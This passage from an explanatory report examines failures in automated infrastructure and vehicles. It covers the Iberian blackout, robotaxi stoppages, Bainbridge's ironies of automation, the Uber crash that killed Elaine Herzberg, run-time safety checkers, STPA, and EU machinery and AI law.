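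The sequence took 24 seconds. The three generation losses in the table total 2,010 megawatts, about 8 percent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain eventually lost, according to Digital Substation. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### Protections that made things worse together

Overvoltage protection disconnects a generator before high voltage can damage it. This is the right response for a single plant in danger, but if the plant was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage at other plants and may cause them to disconnect too.

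Automatic load shedding cuts off some customers when the grid's frequency falls. In an ordinary shortage, this reduces demand to match supply. Here the underlying problem was high voltage, which load shedding tends to worsen by reducing the load on the lines. Both countries' load-shedding schemes activated as planned but could not stop the collapse.

Protection systems disconnected the lines to France when the grids on either side fell out of step. This kept the disturbance from spreading, and the rest of Europe was barely affected, apart from a small area of France near the border. But it also left Spain and Portugal without support from the larger grid.

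An invented example shows how sensitive such a chain can be. Suppose the voltage is 432 kilovolts. There are five plants, and each one that disconnects raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. The first plant disconnects because of a fault. The others disconnect to protect themselves when the voltage exceeds their settings in the table.

| Plant | Disconnects above | Voltage after it disconnects |
|---|---|---|
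| First | Faulty transformer | 435 kV |
| Second | 434 kV | 438 kV |
| Third | 437 kV | 441 kV |
| Fourth | 440 kV | 444 kV |
| Fifth | 443 kV | 447 kV |

All five plants disconnect. If the second plant were set to disconnect at 436 kilovolts instead of 434, the voltage would stop at 435 and the other four would keep running. Someone who tested each plant separately could find that every switch worked as designed and still miss the danger that one disconnection would trigger the rest.

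The panel found that many protection settings in Spain differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so when they cut their output they also absorbed less, regardless of the voltage.

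The blackout didn't require AI, because the protective devices followed fixed rules, like the pump that stops when the tank reaches 4 metres. It also isn't a reason for people to take over from automatic protection, since an operator could have done little in 24 seconds, and the reactors that people had to switch on by hand were among the slowest parts of the system. The panel recommends improving automatic voltage control and protection settings, which it considers already technically feasible.

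### One repair for every machine

Shared software also lets a company correct a mistake everywhere at once. Suppose a fault strands each car on one day in 10,000 on average. In a fleet of 1,000, it appears about once every ten days, and if engineers fix it after the third case, it never strands the other 997 cars. A thousand human drivers who learned only from their own mistakes would each have to make the mistake once.

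This is useful for faults that appear in one car at a time, but less useful for those that appear only when many cars meet the same conditions at once. Waymo said its policy of asking for confirmation had worked during smaller power cuts. Those successes did not show that a large power cut would overwhelm remote staff.

A repair sent to every car can still fail. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones covered almost 3,900 cars, according to Trock, but its cars entered a closed work zone again after the update. Sending a repair to every car is much easier than proving that it works at every construction site. The repair for dark traffic lights was also unlikely to help with crowds or floods.

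Updates can themselves cause the next common failure, as CrowdStrike's did. Companies can reduce this danger by updating a few machines first. Suppose a bad update strands a tenth of the cars that receive it on the first day. If a company with 3,000 cars sends it to all of them, about 300 will get stranded. If it starts with 30, only about three will, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

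A company that releases an update to a few cars first can stop the release if those cars show a fault. But a trial on 30 cars in dry weather will not reveal a flaw that appears only in floods. A slow release also delays urgent repairs for most cars, so the company has to weigh the danger of the old fault against that of a new one.

### Would different programs be safer?

A city could instead use machines with different programs, so that one flaw would not stop them all. Suppose two programs each run 500 of the 1,000 cars, and each has a 0.0001 chance per day of stopping all its cars. A stoppage of 500 cars happens about once in 14 years, twice as often as the full stoppage with one program. If the two programs fail independently, both stop on the same day only about once in 270,000 years. The average number of stranded cars stays the same, but the hours of blocked road from mass stoppages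 fall by about half because the queues for tow trucks are shorter.

Driving programs from different companies may not fail independently, however. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult. Driving programs might share weaknesses for similar reasons, especially if the companies train them on similar data.

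Using different programs also does little to prevent failures with outside causes. A deep flood can stop any make of car, and two companies' cars may rely on the same phone network. The plants that disconnected in Spain used several kinds of technology and were in different provinces, but they were all exposed to the voltage on the same grid. Diversity helps most against flaws in a particular program or update.

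Using two driving programs instead of one is also expensive, because developers have to develop, test and repair both, and emergency crews have to learn how each kind of car behaves. If the total amount of driving stays the same, each program gets only half the miles, so it takes twice as long to gather enough evidence about rare crashes.

The second program may also drive less safely. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, or 18 for every 100 that humans would have had. If half the fleet switched to a program with only 60 percent fewer, the average would rise to 29. The city would then have about 60 percent more injury crashes every year, but a complete stoppage would be much rarer. The switch could do more harm than good if a stoppage mainly delays traffic, but it could be worthwhile if a stoppage would block ambulances after an earthquake.

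## People as the back-up: supervision, takeover and lost skill

The last backup for an autonomous system is usually a person. A supervisor takes the wheel, a remote helper responds to a car's request for guidance, or a plant operator starts a pump by hand. These people must do a job that a machine normally does, and start when something has already gone wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about process plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any automated system that relies on people in an emergency. It runs roughly as follows:

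- Designers automate the tasks they can specify. Operators keep the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine.
- Skills fade without use. An operator who once ran the plant smoothly may overcorrect like a beginner after years of watching a screen.
- Someone who runs a process by hand knows what it is doing and where it is heading. Operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture, but someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have it.
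- People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.
- A person cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors.
- A machine tends to need help when conditions are unusual, so the person who takes over needs more skill than average.

Better automation gives people less practice and leaves them with harder cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

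Her points about design, checking and unusual conditions rest mainly on reasoning. Researchers have tested her points about attention, awareness and skill, and the results support some better than others.

### How quickly attention lapses

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth tested how well volunteers for Britain's Royal Air Force could keep watching when very little happened. They watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and pressed a key when it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. Their attention fell quickly. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each of the next three. Bainbridge cited Mackworth when she called it impossible to watch effectively for more than about half an hour in such conditions. "Impossible" is too strong, because the volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps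 in the last half-hour.

Real failures are much rarer than 24 an hour, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

Both experiments used artificial tasks, so they apply to cars and pumps only by analogy. A field study reported in 2021 gives more direct evidence. Ten people spent a month driving a Volvo that could steer within its lane and keep its distance, but that the driver had to supervise. By the end of the month, the drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the study shows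 that attention slipped in real traffic as people got used to the system.

### How long drivers take to resume control

The evidence on takeover comes from studies of people controlling physical systems, although mostly in simulators. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond when they had to take over from an automated car. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

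Averages also don't show how slow the slowest people are. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Drivers also need time to regain control after they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, which supports Bainbridge's point that people need time to rebuild a picture of what is happening. Volunteers in a simulator probably expect something to go wrong, so drivers on a real road may be slower.

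### Which skills fade

In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still fly by hand and scan their instruments well, though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge seems to have overestimated how fast manual skills fade in people who once learned them well, but her concern about knowledge and awareness was justified.

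These pilots had learned to fly by hand. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. A study of experienced pilots cannot show how well someone who had only ever supervised the automation would cope.

The best-known recent measurement of skill loss with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 percent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

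The AI may not have caused the whole decline in the doctors' ability to spot growths, because their workload also rose after it arrived and the researchers did not assign patients at random. The doctors still steered the instrument by hand throughout, so the finding applies only by analogy to a plant operator who has stopped running a pump.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed her. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

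NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence almost moment by moment.

| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded or did | What the supervisor did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
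| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; began a one-second pause | Looking down |
| 1 | Pause continued | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the supervisor steered | Took the wheel |

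The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The one-second pause was meant to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. Uber expected the supervisor to act during that second, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make the impact less severe.

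The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies. The brakes also could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

The supervisor had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. When she looked up, the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg and needed about 20 to stop, so braking alone would not have prevented a collision even if she had reacted instantly.

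The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its supervisors and its lack of measures against complacency. Both findings are compatible with Bainbridge's argument. The supervisor could have paid attention, but Uber should have expected some supervisors to stop paying attention after dozens of uneventful trips.

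### When a second machine is the better backup

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk to see what its own emergency braking would have done. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But it would have monitored the road throughout and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, before the supervisor looked up.

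Bainbridge wrote that a person is too slow to handle a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the harm would be unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

A human supervisor is still useful when there is a second machine. Suppose a distracted supervisor misses 34 percent of dangerous mistakes and an emergency brake misses 15 percent. If their failures are independent, only about 5 percent of the mistakes get past both. People and machines also tend to make different kinds of mistake.

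Adding a machine can make a person's job harder. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work. In another study, people performed a single task better by hand, but an autopilot helped in a busy cockpit simulator. Assistance seems most useful when people have too much to do.

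After the crash, Uber changed its cars so that Volvo's collision warning and braking stayed available while Uber's own software was driving. The NTSB judged that this reduced the risk. The incompatibility between the two systems was therefore an engineering problem that Uber could have solved before testing on public roads.

### Remote helpers for a thousand cars

Robotaxis have no supervisor on board, and their remote staff mostly don't supervise them either. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its staff do not continuously monitor the cars. They respond when a car sends a question, such as whether a road is closed, and the car can accept or reject the answer. Staff therefore don't have to watch for hours while nothing happens, but they see each scene for the first time and have to understand it within seconds.

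The average number of helpers at work at any moment is

$$\text{busy helpers} = \frac{\text{cars} \times \text{minutes per request}}{\text{minutes between requests from each car}}$$

If 1,000 cars each ask for one minute of help every two hours, about 8 helpers are busy:

$$\frac{1000 \times 1}{120} \approx 8.3$$

If a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes, the company needs 200:

$$\frac{1000 \times 1}{5} = 200$$

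Even on a normal day, it needs more than eight helpers because requests sometimes come close together. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and nine helpers, about three in four requests would wait, for an average of 1.5 minutes. With twelve, fewer than one in five would wait, for an average of about 16 seconds.

Twelve helpers would be overwhelmed in the power cut. If each car can drive for four minutes after an answer before it needs another, the helpers' 12 answers a minute keep only about 48 cars moving. Once the queue has built up, another 12 cars are getting help and 940 are waiting, each for about 78 minutes. This case is invented and much worse than the San Francisco power cut, but it shows that a service with 50 percent more staff than it normally needs can still come to a near standstill.

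Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage in San Francisco looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to SFCTA, the same surge in requests for help from the cars also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City staff therefore had to wait to report a stuck car.

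In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute to answer, the staff could keep up only if each car sent less than one request every 43 minutes on average. Waymo says an answer usually takes seconds, so they could probably handle more frequent requests.

Outsiders can't calculate it because they don't know how often cars ask for help. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, and all of them refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The California filings count help for stopped cars, but not the questions that cars resolve while they wait for an answer. In a letter to Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said that its trucks could drive safely without an answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to him that better software had reduced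 its rate of requests per mile.

Markey's office also criticises signal delays, which the companies reported as typically about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. It cites research finding that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. But most of the companies' helpers only give advice, and a quarter of a second matters little when an answer takes several seconds. The delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

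Remote staff can also make a safe car do something dangerous. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote helper gave it incorrect information. Every company had assured Senator Markey that its vehicles would reject unsafe advice. That check evidently failed, perhaps because the car had requested help with something it could not assess itself.

### Plant staff who have never run the plant by hand

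When attackers locked operators out of water controllers in July 2026, some utilities kept the water flowing by hand. Doing this requires manual switches that still work and enough staff who know how to use them.

Having enough staff can be the hardest part of running pumps by hand. Suppose a town draws a steady 1 cubic metre a minute from its tank, and staff keep the level between 2 and 4 metres. The tank takes 200 minutes to drain to 2 metres and 100 to refill, so someone has to visit the pump about ten times a day to switch it on or off. If each visit takes half an hour, including travel, one person on duty around the clock can look after about five such tanks. A utility with 20 tanks would need four people on duty at all times, or about 17 full-time staff. If it has cut its workforce below that because the pumps are automated, training those who remain will not be enough.

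Automation can also hide a problem until it is too large to manage. If a pipe starts to leak, the controller runs the pump longer, and the level on the screen stays normal. When the pump can no longer keep up, the operator suddenly has to deal with a large leak. To prevent this, Bainbridge recommended that control systems also monitor for unusual changes. An alarm on the daily running time of the town's pump would reveal the leak much earlier.

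Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills fresh by running the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, where that is impractical, by practising on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach people how to work through unfamiliar problems.

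The evidence for regular drills is good but indirect. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined studies of how skills changed when people stopped practising. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92 percent of people had at the end of training. Physical tasks suffered less than mental ones, much as with the airline pilots. Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers take over faster after an earlier takeover also suggests that practice helps. Neither result shows how often waterworks staff should practise.

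However quickly people forget their skills, a drill also checks whether they can still operate the system by hand. The Department of Homeland Security warned in 2015 that manual overrides could disappear unintentionally. A team that tries to run the pump by hand every month will discover a missing switch before an emergency. The drill also shows how long the work takes and how many people it needs.

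Inexperienced staff may make mistakes during hands-on practice. The town can limit the danger by practising at a quiet time with the high-water switch active. A simulator is safer for a process that can fail within seconds.

### Emergency crews and cars with no driver

A firefighter can tell a human driver to reverse out of the way, and most drivers will understand even an unusual gesture. With an empty robotaxi, the firefighter may have to phone the company or get in and move it.

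On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA wrote to driverless-car developers about interference with emergency services, according to Overdrive's *Driverless developers must prioritize emergency responders*. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes "a clear pattern" over several months in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA gives no total or rate, so its statement doesn't show whether robotaxis get in the way more often per mile than human drivers.

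A manual override can help in an emergency. After a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas, a deputy constable got into an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews and drove it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). This was possible because the car still had a steering wheel and pedals, which Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi lacks. One case doesn't show how often overrides work, but without one the crews would have had to wait for Waymo or push the car aside.

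Emergency crews also need to know how to use the controls. For *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) spent 20 months on a guide for Texas crews and a separate guide to recognising automated vehicles. Several companies started or stopped operating in the state during that time, and the researchers warn that some of their information may already be out of date. Crews therefore need repeated training as vehicles change, and a common procedure for every make would be easier to remember under pressure. The guides are a sensible start, but they do not show that training makes crews faster.

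Training emergency crews could also make companies less careful about retrieving their own cars. At the San Francisco hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to remove disabled vehicles. Crews had moved at least two vehicles during the power cut, when they also had fires and medical calls to attend.

California will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay during the power cut would have exceeded that limit. But a person in cardiac arrest can die within minutes, so a much shorter delay can be fatal. In such a case, an officer who can move the car at once is a better backup than a fine for the company.

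## Designing and regulating for accidents and attacks together

The deputy constable in Dallas could drive the empty Waymo away from the explosion because the car let a stranger take the wheel, which would also help a car thief. Safety engineers generally want people to be able to get out, stop a machine and take it over, while security engineers want to keep strangers away from the controls. Some measures, like the overflow pipe on the water tank, serve both aims, but where the aims conflict, somebody has to decide which comes first.

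### Where safety and security conflict

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

Electronic locks on buildings raise a similar problem. If a lock opens when the power fails, a burglar can cut the power to get in, but if it stays locked, a fire that cuts the power can trap people inside. Designers can often avoid this choice with a mechanical bar on the inside that lets people leave while the outside stays locked.

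Fallback states are harder to fix. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, which made the cars stop until somebody took the cones off. Stopping protects passengers when something blocks the sensors, but it also lets anyone with a cone block a lane. A car that ignored the cone might be driving with part of its view blocked. A car could instead creep to the kerb using its remaining sensors, which would do less harm than stopping in the lane, but an attacker could still choose when and where it pulled over.

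Security updates can invalidate a safety approval. Safety engineers test a particular version of a program, and a new version may behave differently even if it only repairs a network flaw. If repeating the tests takes a month, the owner has to spend that month running either software with a known flaw or software that nobody has fully tested. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the safety functions in a small separate program and updating everything else without changing it. The separation must also keep attackers out, since the attackers who used Triton reached a separate safety system over the network.

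### Why a list of broken parts is not enough

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by listing a system's parts and asking how each could fail and what would follow. They also draw fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The calculation about the two probes at Taum Sauk is a small example. These methods still work well for pumps and gauges, which wear out at rates engineers can measure.

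Software doesn't wear out. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, 2021) compares it to a building's blueprint rather than the building, because it carries out its designers' assumptions, including the wrong ones. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, and a number became too large for the space the program allowed for it.

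The tank could overflow in a similar way. Suppose the learned scheduler orders the pump to stop when the gauge reads 4.9 metres. The gauge is accurate to within 5 centimetres, the controller reads it once a minute, and the pump takes two minutes to stop. On a quiet night, the water could be at 4.95 metres when the gauge reads 4.9, and could rise another 9 centimetres before the pump stops. It would then be at 5.04 metres, which is over the wall, although every part has worked within its specification.

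*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) identifies two further difficulties. Nobody can write a complete specification of how to recognise a person in a camera image, so engineers can't fully check a learned program against one. Existing safety standards were also written when most machines were closed systems with little automation. A scheduler that fetches weather forecasts and electricity prices from other companies is not a closed system, because its owner doesn't control everything that affects it.

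### One analysis for both kinds of cause

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from a harm and looks for commands that could lead to it. A broken part is only one possible cause. For example, a robotaxi could block an ambulance even if all its parts were working.

The analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, a patient dying because an ambulance arrives late. They then name a hazard that could lead to it, a robotaxi stopped in the only passable lane when an ambulance needs to get through. Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The driving software commands the brakes and steering, remote staff answer the software's questions, and emergency crews can phone the company or move the car.

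For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The table does this for the command to stop and wait.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it when it should | The car drives into the emergency scene |
| The software gives it when it shouldn't | The car stops in the only open lane |
| It comes too early or too late | The car stops in the middle of a junction instead of before it |
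| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car is still waiting for an answer when the ambulance arrives |

Finally, they look for causes. A car might wait too long by accident because a power cut has overwhelmed the remote staff or because heavy rain drowns out the siren. Someone could also cause the delay deliberately by jamming the phone network, or by taking over a remote worker's account and telling the car to wait. Some causes involve neither a fault nor a break-in, such as a 2025 prank in which about 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street.

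One remedy may deal with several causes. If the car starts to clear the lane when an ambulance approaches, without waiting for an outside response, neither a backlog nor a jammer can keep it in the way. The analysts then examine the remedy in the same way. Someone could play a recorded siren to make cars move, so a car should move slowly and only into space that its sensors show to be clear.

STPA suits attacks because analysts can use it without knowing how likely an attack is. But it doesn't show which of a hundred possible causes to fix first. It also depends on the analysts' imagination, and they might overlook a cause as simple as a traffic cone. Published comparisons have often found that STPA reveals causes that older methods miss, but most cover a single system, and finding more causes doesn't prove that there will be fewer accidents. A utility could reasonably use STPA to find dangerous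 commands and use fault trees to estimate how often worn parts will cause them.

### A simple checker for a complex controller

No analysis can predict everything that a learned program will do. Run-time assurance instead limits what the program can do while it operates, as a hard-wired switch would limit the town's AI agent. For the learned scheduler, it would work like this:

1. The learned scheduler decides when to run the pump.
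2. A simple checker reads the gauge every minute and compares the depth with a limit that engineers have proved safe.
3. If the water reaches the limit, the checker disconnects the scheduler and a simple controller stops the pump.
4. The scheduler gets control back once the level has fallen far enough.

The limit has to be below the top of the wall, because the water keeps rising until the pump has stopped. If $H$ is the height of the wall, $\varepsilon$ the gauge's largest error, $v$ the fastest possible rise, $T$ the time between checks and $S$ the time the pump takes to stop, the highest safe limit is

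$$L = H - \varepsilon - v\,(T + S) = 5 - 0.05 - 0.03 \times (1 + 2) = 4.86 \text{ m}$$

This holds for any command the scheduler might send, including one sent by an attacker who controls it. Engineers therefore need to verify a line of arithmetic and a small program, but don't need to verify the learned program.

The US Air Force has used the same idea on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a pilot in place of the complex controller. A program predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a map of the terrain, and pulls the aircraft up at the last moment if the pilot hasn't. The Air Force credits the program with saving more than ten pilots.

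The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the checker and the scheduler read the same gauge, one false reading gives both the wrong water level. If the town later adds a second pump of the same size, the water can rise 6 centimetres a minute, and the safe limit drops to 4.77 metres. A checker still set to 4.86 would let the tank overflow. The checker should also be hard-wired if possible, or at least off the network. Bakirtzis mentions the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients lethal doses between 1985 and 1987. It was the first model in its line to rely entirely on software for safety.

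The simple controller also needs a safe action to take, and sometimes there isn't one. During a large fire, hydrants might draw 5 cubic metres a minute while the pump supplies 3, so the water level falls by 2 centimetres a minute whichever controller is running. A car on a freeway has a similar problem, since stopping in a lane can cause a crash.

Run-time assurance is also harder for cars because the checker has to know where people are, and usually a learned program finds them. A checker that relied on the Cruise car's own classification of its collision would have let the car pull over. Schneider and colleagues suggest several layers of checks, with the simplest one last and better ones before it so that it rarely has to act. The last layer could be an automatic brake that reacts to any solid object ahead, but if it brakes for harmless objects, other drivers may hit the car from behind.

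### Reassessing risk during operation

A fixed limit has to suit the worst conditions, so it is too strict most of the time. Schneider and colleagues instead describe dynamic risk management, in which the machine keeps monitoring its surroundings and the state of its sensors, estimates the risk of its next planned action, and adjusts the plan, much as a careful driver slows down in fog.

Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then loses 6 metres per second of speed every second. If it can see $d$ metres ahead, it can stop in time at any speed $v$ for which

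$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6} \le d$$

That allows about 29 mph when the car can see 20 metres and 43 mph when it can see 40. A car with a limit fixed for 20 metres would never exceed 29 mph, even on a clear day, whereas one that measures how far it can see could go faster when the air clears.

An autonomous car's safety can depend on how accurately it measures range. If it estimates 40 metres when the true range is 20, it will hit a stationary obstacle at about 35 mph. Dirt on a lens or deliberate interference with the sensor could cause that mistake.

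Schneider and colleagues also want machines from different manufacturers to exchange guarantees when they work together. For example, a truck might signal to the one behind it how hard it can brake. A false guarantee would spread a fault or an attack from one truck to the next. Their paper presents an architecture and some of its building blocks, but no results from a fleet in service. They consider it an open question which risk factors a machine should track and exactly where the border between safe and unsafe lies.

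A utility can do a simpler version of this without new research. When the authorities warn of attacks on a type of controller it owns, it can temporarily narrow the range of water levels its scheduler may choose.

### What European law requires

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. None of the four main EU laws in this area creates such a status, and they all place the duties on companies and other organisations. The table shows how things stood on 5 December 2026.

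| Law | Start date | Postponed? | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | No | Manufacturer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | No | Manufacturer |
| Product Liability Directive | Products first sold or used after 8 December 2026 | No | Manufacturer, and also the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
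| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 | Developer, and the organisation using the system |
| AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Yes, from 2 August 2027 | Developer, and the organisation using the system |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) addresses accidents and attacks together by requiring manufacturers to protect safety software against "accidental or intentional corruption" and to design controls that withstand both faults and foreseeable malicious attempts. A machine that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, a limit similar to the one run-time assurance would enforce. Designers must also avoid monitoring jobs that need long concentration, which Bainbridge criticised. According to a summary by the European Parliament, safety components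 that keep learning need an outside assessor.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, to match the Cyber Resilience Act. EU lawmakers amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but did not change its start date.

That amendment was part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026.

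The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers without guaranteed protection for two years. That objection is only partly answered by the general safety requirements for machines, which still apply in the meantime, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The AI Act's own rules for AI in products were postponed to the same day in 2028, so machinery would have faced the extra year's wait even if it had stayed under the Act. The content of the Commission's requirements is a larger uncertainty than the delay.

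AI used as a safety component in a water or power system falls under the stand-alone rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists a later date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act already set that date for systems in service before the high-risk rules begin, so a town shouldn't assume it applies to a new purchase.

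The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A program that only improves performance no longer qualifies automatically, provided that its failure would not endanger anyone, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The town's scheduler is meant to save electricity, so its classification may depend on whether a bad decision could flood the street. A high-water switch that the scheduler can't override might therefore affect its legal status as well as the risk of flooding.

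The EU Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), even in products sold before this requirement took effect (Freshfields, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026*, 2026). The duty to design secure products starts only on 11 December 2027 (Springlex, *Article 71 Entry into force and application*). If a town buys a pump controller in 2026 and keeps it for 15 years, the manufacturer will therefore have to report these flaws and incidents but won't have to redesign the controller.

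**Compensation.** The first three kinds of duty concern authorities, while the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*). The directive treats software as a product, and courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

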